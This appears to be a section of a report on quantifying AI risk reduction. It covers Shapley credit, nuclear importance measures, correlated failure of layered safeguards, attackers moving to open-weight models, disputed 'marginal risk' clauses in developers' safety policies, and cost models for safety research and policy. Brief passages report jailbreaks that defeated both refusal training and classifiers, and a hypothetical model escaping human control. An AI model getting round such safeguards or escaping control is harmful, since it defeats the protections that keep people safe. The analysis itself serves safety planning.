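In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues for assigning credit by Shapley value instead of by counterfactual credit, which is the difference between the world with a contributor and the world without. The counterfactual credit of all contributors can add up to more than the total effect, as above, or to nothing. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so the world would still have had calculus if one of them had not invented it. Each gets no counterfactual credit but has a Shapley value of one half. The same applies to blame. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a dangerous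 model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway, but Shapley values assign each person a tenth of the blame.

Sempere acknowledges that the values depend on how the analyst groups the contributors. Suppose the safeguard consists of a classifier and a team that keeps it up to date, and neither is useful without the other. If we count them as two contributors instead of one, their combined value falls from 0.51 units to 0.45 and the medical response's value rises from 0.26 to 0.32, even though the measures and their effects are the same. The calculation also takes a lot of work when there are many measures, because twenty measures can form more than a million combinations and each needs its own risk estimate.

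Shapley values can also lead a funder to the wrong choice. Suppose the safeguard will stay in place, and the funder can pay either for the medical response or for work on an unrelated danger that would remove 0.15 units. The response has the higher Shapley value, at 0.26, but would remove only 0.09 units, so the funder should choose the other project.

Sempere argues for using Shapley values in decisions because people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can achieve less as a group. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two separate projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If each expects the other to join the joint project, each counts a gain of 15 from joining and only 10 from a separate project, so both join and together they produce 15 units instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each is credited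 with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

But if Bob has already committed his money to the joint project, Alice would fund a separate one under the same rule. The joint project would fail, and the total would be 10 instead of 15. Alice and Bob mainly need to coordinate, which they could do by comparing the totals for each plan. Counterfactual impact therefore seems the right guide for choosing the next grant when other people's decisions are fixed, and Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards.

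### Importance measures in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers use "importance measures" to rank the safety features of a power plant. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two of them. Risk reduction worth compares the present risk, R₀, with R⁻, the risk if a feature never failed, and helps engineers decide which features to improve. Risk achievement worth compares R₀ with R⁺, the risk if the feature always failed, and helps them decide which features to maintain most carefully.

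The Fussell-Vesely measure (FV) is roughly the share of the present risk that involves a failure of the feature. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) relates it to risk reduction worth by RRW = 1 / (1 − FV). Birnbaum's measure is the difference between the two hypothetical risks. The table applies all four importance measures to the invented example with both safety measures in place, so R₀ is 0.09.

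| Importance measure | Formula | Safeguard | Medical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R₀ / R⁻ | 1.4 | Infinite |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | R⁺ / R₀ | 4.8 | 2 |
| Fussell-Vesely (FV) | (R₀ − R⁻) / R₀ | 0.28 | 1 |
| Birnbaum | R⁺ − R⁻ | 0.365 | 0.18 |

A perfect safeguard would still leave 0.065 units of harm, from attackers who succeed without AI, while a perfect medical response would leave none. The response therefore ranks first for improvement on both risk reduction worth and Fussell-Vesely. The safeguard ranks first for maintenance on risk achievement worth, because harm would rise almost fivefold if it stopped working. But nobody can build a perfect medical response, so its infinite risk reduction worth doesn't show that money spent on it would achieve more than money spent on the safeguard.

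None of the four is the marginal risk reduction, but a variant of risk achievement worth is. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) notes that the 1983 report also defines risk achievement worth as a difference, R⁺ − R₀. For the safeguard, this is 0.43 − 0.09, or 0.34 units, the same as its marginal reduction when it is added second.

Birnbaum's measure shows how much improving a safeguard would reduce risk. In the example, the safeguard behaves as if it failed about 6.8% of the time, since 0.068 × 0.43 + 0.932 × 0.065 is roughly 0.09. If a better classifier halved that failure rate, harm would fall by 0.034 × (0.43 − 0.065), or about 0.012 units a year. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, note that Birnbaum's measure ignores how often the feature fails, which may be a weakness. They suggest starting with rough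 estimates, then collecting good data only for the features that score highest. A developer could use the same approach to decide which safeguards most need further red-teaming.

Vrbanić and colleagues show that a safeguard's risk achievement worth can never exceed one divided by its probability of failure. A safeguard that fails half the time can't score above 2, because the present risk already includes its many failures. A high score therefore means that safety depends heavily on a safeguard that rarely fails.

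Suppose a single safeguard stands between attackers and a catastrophe, and it fails 10% of the time. Improving it so that it fails 5% of the time halves the risk, and so does adding a second safeguard that fails half the time. But if the original safeguard later stopped working altogether, every attack would succeed without the second safeguard, and only half would succeed with it. A red-team test of the original safeguard alone would not measure this advantage of adding the second.

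The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) warns that features can be unimportant individually but important as a group. For instance, if two filters block exactly the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a risk achievement worth of 1, the lowest possible. Someone who used those scores to decide what to cut might remove both. The committee also says the scores are only as accurate as the underlying risk model, and prefers to calculate a decision's effect on risk directly where possible.

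### When protections fail together

A second safeguard that works half the time halves the risk only if it fails independently of the first. Safeguards do not fail independently in a common-cause failure, where one event or weakness defeats several at once.

Suppose two layers of protection each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. Engineers often allow for common causes by assuming that a share β of each layer's failures also defeats the other layer. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

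βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. If a fifth of failures are shared, the result is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. The table also gives the result for three layers, assuming a shared failure defeats all three.

| Share of failures in common | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
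| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If each layer fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, adding a third layer makes complete failure ten times rarer. If a fifth of each layer's failures are shared by all the layers, adding the third reduces the chance of complete failure by less than a quarter. A developer with two layers would then gain more by halving the share of shared failures, which lowers that chance from 2.6% to 1.8%, than by adding a third layer.

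Layers can also fail together without a common flaw, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose a tenth of attackers get past any given layer 55% of the time, and the rest do so 5% of the time. Each layer then fails 10% of the time on average. But two layers both fail in about 3.3% of attacks (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²), rather than the 1% that multiplying their averages would give. The skilled tenth account for 93% of those double failures.

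OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth" made up of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. How much each layer adds depends on how often the layers fail together, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 in earlier sections shows that AI safeguards sometimes do. The universal bypass in Anthropic's public test defeated both the model's refusal training and the classifiers. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute have got past the blocking layers of every system they tested. Organisational mistakes can also cause joint failures. While Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for contractors, improving those classifiers would not have protected that traffic.

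These cases don't show how large the shared part is. In Anthropic's test with machine-generated attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If they also miss about 5% of the attacks that the model refuses by itself, the two layers are independent on this set. If they miss almost none of those, the same attacks tend to defeat both. A developer could find out which is true by running every attack against each layer separately and counting how often both fail.

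Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies, and they recommend statistical tools that can represent them, such as Bayesian networks. Without good data, it is reasonable to expect a second layer to add more if it works differently from the first. For example, a disguised request that fools one classifier may well fool another, but it does not affect a hospital's stock of medicines.

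### Attackers who switch to another model

An attacker can also avoid a safeguard by using a different model. A safeguard on a closed model, which only its developer controls, withholds a dangerous ability only until a model without safeguards has the same ability. Users can remove the protections from an open-weight model, so how long the safeguard helps depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which closed models were only slightly ahead. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months. The lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill than for general ability.

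If every attacker switched to the open model after four months, a safeguard that would otherwise remove 0.68 units of harm a year would remove about 0.23 units in total. That estimate is too high for long projects that are under way when the open model appears. In the earlier example, attackers who work for 12 months succeed 5% of the time with an unguarded assistant and about 1.5% of the time with a guarded one. If they can switch after four months, their four guarded months are equivalent to 1.3 unguarded months, and with the remaining eight they have the equivalent of 9.3 unguarded months. Interpolation gives a success rate of about 3.8% for that amount of work. The safeguard therefore lowers these attackers' success rate by about 1.2 percentage points instead of 3.5, a loss of about two-thirds of its effect.

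Developers keep releasing more capable models, so safeguards might keep attackers about four months behind the best ones. The benefit then depends on how fast the risk from unguarded models is growing. If that risk doubles every year, and perfect safeguards on closed models limit attackers to what was available four months earlier, the safeguards reduce risk by 1 − 2^(−4/12), or about 21%. With a one-year lag the reduction would be 50%, and if the risk weren't growing, it would be zero. A four-month lag can reduce risk further if defenders use the time to prepare, for example by improving order screening before attackers have the new ability.

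A safeguard can still reduce risk when a rival's model offers the same dangerous help, because not all attackers will switch to that model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that would have to hold for the safeguard to add nothing: attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable. They consider the third unlikely because models can have complementary strengths.

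If 70% of attackers switched to another model and they were typical of attackers overall, the safeguard would still remove 0.20 units a year. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because persistent attackers are the most likely to look for another model, and in the example those who keep going for a year account for half of the safeguard's benefit.

### The dispute over "marginal risk" clauses

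Some developers account for displacement in their safety policies. They assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a baseline, which sometimes includes rivals' models. A developer could then relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found provisions that explicitly or implicitly allowed such comparisons in the policies of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

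OpenAI's April 2025 clause is one of the most detailed. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

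Meta's 2025 policy treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would meet the definition, because the other could still cause the catastrophe. Counterfactual reasoning likewise gives neither Newton nor Leibniz credit for calculus, because each invented it independently.

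The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard costs money and inconveniences users, so it makes little sense to keep one that no longer makes anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, applies similar reasoning when choosing which risks to cover. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

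Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make the comparison reliably. The company would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival's protections work, and rivals may keep some protections secret. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

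The reasoning also fails for harms that don't depend on an attacker choosing the easiest model. For example, bad health advice does more damage as more people use unsafe models. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1.99%, almost double the risk from one.

Another objection is that small increases add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each developer raises the total risk by 5%, an amount it considers negligible. After one round the risk is 34% higher, and after three rounds it is 2.4 times the original. Williams and colleagues also fear a faster decline, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. They compare the clauses to an aircraft manufacturer asking to relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had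 killed more people.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

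Although Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", the May 2025 version quoted by Williams and colleagues allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, makes the same point in the company's defence, arguing that the earlier commitments were never as binding as many people thought.

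The invented example helps show where each side is right. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and attackers can switch freely between them. Without the medical response, expected harm is 0.18 units a year while both developers have safeguards, and it rises to 0.86 if one drops them. The other can then drop its own safeguards without adding to expected harm, and each can then blame the other's model for the whole increase. Shapley values would assign each developer half of the increase, or 0.34 units.

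As Anthropic's argument implies, a developer that then restored its safeguards alone would achieve nothing, while both developers restoring theirs could remove 0.68 units. But the argument doesn't excuse whichever developer drops its safeguards first, and it leaves out rivals' reactions, which are part of a measure's effect. If the second developer kept its safeguards and this made its rival even ten percentage points more likely to restore its own, that would remove an expected 0.068 units a year.

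A company can limit the gradual erosion by choosing a fixed baseline. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests measuring a model's added risk against a world with only the best AI of 2023, so a rival's release can't make the model look less dangerous. Anthropic also promises to keep protections against known weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever other companies do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's regular risk reports will assess overall risk as well as marginal risk, so readers could see the total rising even when each company's own addition looks small.

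## Can research, field-building and policy be put on the same scale?

Research grants, fellowships for young researchers and campaigns for new laws affect risk indirectly, through several other people's decisions. An analyst has to estimate that indirect effect to compare them with a filter or a stock of medicines.

Analysts put research, field-building and policy on the same scale in two ways. Top-down models start with a guess at how much risk a whole field could remove, then divide that reduction among the people or dollars involved. Bottom-up models estimate one project's chance of success, then its adoption, and then its effect on harm.

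### Dividing an assumed total

One simple top-down model estimates the value of an AI safety career in microdooms. It assumes that existential risk would fall by 20 percentage points if the workforce grew from nothing to an "ideal" 100,000 people. It puts the current workforce at 350 and assumes that every doubling removes the same amount of risk, which makes the benefit logarithmic:

R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

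Adding one person to n workers therefore reduces the risk by about 0.20 / (n × ln 100,000), where ln 100,000 is about 11.51. The reduction is 0.0000496, or just under 50 microdooms, at 350 workers (the published figure is 49), and 17 microdooms at 1,000 workers.

The ideal size of the field has little effect on the estimate, because raising it to 10 million people would still leave 35 microdooms per career. Whether the 20 points include risk already removed matters more. The curve implies that the first 350 people have already removed about 10 of them. If growing from 350 to 100,000 people would remove all 20, an extra career would be worth 101 microdooms.

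A second version assumes that the 350 people currently lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The average person then averts 286 microdooms and the median person only 31. Someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is still below average. The published percentiles fit a Pareto curve so skewed that the most productive person would account for about a third of the total.

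In both versions, the 350 people in the field have together reduced risk by about 10 points, or 291 microdooms each. The logarithmic curve gives a much lower figure for the next person because the easiest gains have already been made. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more career needs that lower, marginal figure.

Two models can also give similar values for a doubling of research effort but very different values for a career. A calculator published in 2026 with the post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes that each doubling cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. If the risk is 25%, that is 1.25 percentage points, almost the same as the 1.2 points in the logarithmic model. But the calculator's other inputs make an extra career worth about 0.6 microdooms, some 80 times less than in the logarithmic model. It measures the field as roughly 15,000 research-years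 instead of 350 people, and it assumes that a new graduate adds only 1.7 research-years before advanced AI arrives. It also counts only 30% of that work, assuming that someone else would probably have done the rest.

NunoSempere prefers the top-down approach because one researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to picture. He assumes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that it consists of 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. The result is a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. That range reflects the uncertainty, but a funder could use it to justify almost any grant.

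### What should a whole country spend?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts from money instead of people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he considers a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after T years. If N people each spend x on reducing it, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of the spending. Since α is hard to picture, Jones works with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's gross domestic product (GDP) on reducing it. If people spend a share s of GDP every year, the fraction of removable risk left after T years is (1 − ξ)^(sT).

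In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, ξ is 0.5 and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model compares this reduction with the consumption people give up. It values each American life at $10 million, as US government agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations.

| Effectiveness (ξ) | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Removable risk eliminated | Remaining risk |
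|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |

Optimal spending rises with effectiveness at first, because the money achieves more, and then falls because less money is enough. In ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't name the exact amount, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

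However, the baseline inputs don't seem to support the amounts in the table. GDP per person is about $85,000. Spending one year's GDP lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, for a reduction in risk worth $33,000. The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost.

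If all ten years of cost were included, optimal spending would be zero in every row of the table, though only barely in the last. At a starting risk of 5%, a median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it would be about 8% of GDP. His conclusion may therefore still be right, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline, future generations are given some weight, or there are cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

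Cheaper ways to reduce risk may well exist. If American GDP is $31 trillion, the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline reduce risk at roughly $900 billion per basis point, at least 700 times the figures in NunoSempere's range. The gap exists partly because Jones assumes a smaller risk and partly because the curves have different shapes. Jones's exponential curve is nearly straight at low spending, so the first billion dollars achieves little more than the hundredth. On the logarithmic curve, the earliest work achieves by far the most. Because current spending is so small, the choice of curve matters a great deal, and neither model has data to support its choice.

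### Following one project to its effect

A bottom-up estimate needs no total for the field. Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of producing the safeguard in the uplift-model example, which removes 0.68 expected successful attacks a year. If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that developers adopt the safeguard, and the project gives it to them one year earlier than they would otherwise have had it. The project is worth

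0.10 × 0.50 × 0.68 × 1 year = 0.034

expected successful attacks averted. This is a total, not a yearly figure, because after that year the world would have had the safeguard anyway. If another team was only a month behind, the value drops to 0.003. If nobody else would have found the safeguard for ten years, it rises to 0.34, provided the safeguard stays useful that long. The figure also assumes that no other measure overlaps with the safeguard.

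Converting the result to microdooms also requires an estimate of the chance that a successful attack leads to an existential catastrophe. The project averts 34 microdooms if that chance is one in 1,000, which is not far from the top-down figure for a whole career, but only 0.34 if it is one in 100,000.

Of these inputs, the safeguard's effect has the most evidence, because red teams can measure how much it slows attackers down. The number of attackers is largely a guess. A funder could check adoption by listing the techniques it paid for five years ago and finding out which ones developers use. The same list would give a rough success rate. If 30 past projects had all failed, the true rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. In 2026, *Have we already lost?* concluded that ambitious technical research had largely not succeeded. If so, 10% may be too high for ambitious projects,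 though that conclusion is about a whole line of research and doesn't give a success rate for individual grants.

The hardest input to estimate is how much sooner the safeguard arrives, since nobody can observe when it would have arrived without the project. Cases where two teams independently found the same thing could give a rough estimate. If teams working on similar problems usually publish within months of each other, assuming that the project brought the safeguard forward by a year would be too optimistic.

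### Counting research-years

Programmes that bring people into the field are one step further from the harm, and their evaluators often don't try to estimate the risk at all. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has compared such programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, which means making models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs. The number of QARYs a person produces is

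status × ability × Σ (time on research × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still being in AI)

summed over the years of a career. A professor counts as ten research scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. The programme's benefit is the difference between this total with the programme and without it. For example, a programme that makes 100 scientists' work 1% more relevant for 60 years produces 60 QARYs, before any discount.

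| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

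One scientist can produce 84 QARYs in a year because the model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant. The social event does so well because it costs only about $15 per person and the model assumes it slightly changes what many senior researchers work on for years afterwards.

The costs are fairly certain, but the assumed changes in people's research and the discount for later research are mostly judgement. The Center treats research as worth 20% less for each year it comes later, so one research-year now is worth six in eight years' time. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year, because there will be better models to study, would value a research-year now at less than a quarter of one in eight years' time. That person and the Center could easily disagree about whether to fund students or established researchers,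 even if they agreed about what each programme does.

The Center chose QARYs partly because estimating the effect on risk would require strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. Leaving out that step makes the estimates easier to check, but they can't be compared with estimates of how much a filter or a law reduces risk. QARYs also exclude work by politicians and lobbyists.

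Adding the missing step can also reveal problems in the estimates. If a scientist's salary reduces risk at $1.8 million per basis point, the lowest price in NunoSempere's range, the $500,000 averts 28 microdooms, or a third of a microdoom per QARY. At that rate, the $5,200 social event would avert about 50 microdooms, as much as a career in the logarithmic model. That is hard to believe and suggests that the QARY model overestimates how much a social event changes people's research.

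### Policy works through other measures

Policy work reduces risk through the measures it causes governments and companies to adopt. In the invented example from earlier, DNA-order screening lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.05% to 0.74%, or by about 31 basis points. A campaign that raised the chance of a law requiring this screening from 40% to 45% would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by a twentieth of that, about 1.6 basis points, for each year that the law made a difference. If half the companies ignored the law, the reduction would halve. If the campaign led a government to pass the law two years sooner, only those two years would count.

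Some policies act on research itself. Several proposals would require AI developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month period in which AI grows from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At first a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the monthly hazard by e^(−S). If safety gets a share s of the compute, knowledge grows at this multiple of its original rate:

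y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Half of the learning therefore continues without any dedicated compute, and doubling the share of compute spent on safety to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan considers a regulator willing to let customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the safety share is held constant, this loss allows a share of nearly 15%. If the developer does more of the safety work early, when the knowledge can protect more of what follows, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

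These are reductions of 240,000 and 110,000 microdooms, so in principle a compute rule can be measured on the same scale as a career. But both figures depend on a judgement about how productive safety research is. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, percentages taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a pause would lower the risk by less than that, the extra compute would also achieve less than calculated. Gan presents the results as what that scenario implies, not as estimates of the actual risk.

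### Work that would have happened anyway

All of these estimates depend on what other people would have done. Researchers have argued about this most over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF began partly as safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, defends that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that it made little difference to AI's commercial progress because other techniques work nearly as well. One estimate in the discussion of his post is that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by only one to four weeks.

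Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that such arguments are dangerous and that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it may seem to. The objection is reasonable when many people use the same excuse, as developers could with the marginal-risk clauses described earlier.

The argument that a technique would have been developed anyway has to apply to its benefits as well as its harms, whoever is right about RLHF. If others would have developed the technique a month later, the research caused only a month's worth of harm by advancing AI and only a month's worth of safety. A funder who uses this argument to dismiss the harm can't then credit the project with a full year of benefit.

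### Can safety work increase the risk?

A fall in one kind of risk may come with a rise in another. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) compares a researcher who improves only a model's safety with one who also improves its general capabilities. Both can report the same gain on a safety test, but the second may not have reduced the overall risk. The paper recommends reporting the effects on both safety and capabilities. Ren and colleagues suggest focusing on safety properties that don't improve automatically as models grow.

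In the bottom-up example, an unguarded assistant adds 0.73 expected successful attacks a year. If the project also made that assistant available 17 days sooner, before any safeguard was ready, the extra attacks would cancel the project's expected benefit of 0.034 attacks prevented. An assistant that already had the safeguard would add only 0.05 attacks a year, so the project would have to bring it forward by about eight months to do as much harm. Very few projects speed up AI by even 17 days, given that the estimate for ChatGPT's release was one to four weeks. But a project with a much smaller expected benefit could do net harm by speeding AI up by a few hours.

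Safety work can also do indirect harm. NunoSempere points out that people worried about AI risk helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted competitors with fewer scruples. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that strong technical research and weak policy are a bad combination. Better safety techniques could make companies and governments confident enough to deploy more dangerous systems, with no law limiting what they could do. If so, research and policy would be worth more together than separately, and a single price per basis point for either would be misleading.

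NunoSempere offers several replies. A funder can choose work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability research, which studies how models produce their answers. A funder can also accept some risk of harm. And drawing attention to AI may no longer matter much, since it already gets so much. The last reply is persuasive for new warnings about AI, but it doesn't apply to techniques that make models more useful.

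A model can include the chance of harm. In the discussion of the career calculator, its author suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the workforce reduces risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected reduction is 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%, so a small chance of harm changes little. At even odds, the expected reduction would be zero, whatever the size of the effect. One reader argued that anyone considering a safety career should first be able to explain how past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. Asking for that explanation seems more useful than adjusting the 10% chance of harm, because that chance varies so much from one kind of work to another.

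### Are invented numbers better than none?

Much of the evidence behind these models is thin. The calculator's 5% per doubling comes from a reader's suggestion in an online discussion, and its author says nobody has measured it. The usual defence, which Righetti gives for his biology estimates, is that explicit guesses are easier to dispute. Critics did find a serious error in the calculator this way. It had attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%, so its results were about 33 times too low by the group's own figure. The author had used a language model to find sources and had probably not checked that number. The calculator's headline result, equivalent to donating $5.1 million a year to effective global health charities, had looked precise despite the error.

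Converting between units also causes errors. In a review of earlier estimates, NunoSempere writes that one model's default settings give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, or $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost would be $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

A reduction in risk can also be worth more than a funder should pay for it. Averting a microdoom saves, in expectation, about 8,000 of the people now alive. If charities can save a life for $5,000, averting a microdoom is worth $40 million, or $4 billion per basis point. NunoSempere illustrates the difference between value and price with headphones that you would value at $6,000 but can buy for less than $500. Someone with a fixed budget should look for the cheapest reductions available, even if more expensive ones would still be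 worth their price.

NunoSempere proposes two rough thresholds for the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point. The lower one, about $5.4 million, is all the money available for reducing existential risk divided by the total risk, and funders should be eager to pay for anything cheaper. Anything above the upper one, about $3 billion, looks too inefficient to fund, because even an effort by much of humanity couldn't buy enough reduction at that price. Even a rough estimate can settle whether to fund a proposal far outside these limits.

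A very uncertain model should also change a funder's estimate only a little. Suppose a funder's prior, based on experience with similar work, is that an extra career averts about one microdoom, give or take a factor of ten, and a model's estimate is 49, give or take a factor of 100. If both errors are lognormal, the model gets a fifth of the weight on a logarithmic scale, and the combined estimate is 49^0.2, or about two microdooms.

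Two research projects that aim at the same safeguard are easier to compare because, as in Righetti's model, guesses that affect both equally cancel out. Comparing either project with a screening law also requires guessing the number of attackers, the harm from each attack and the chance that someone else would have done the work.
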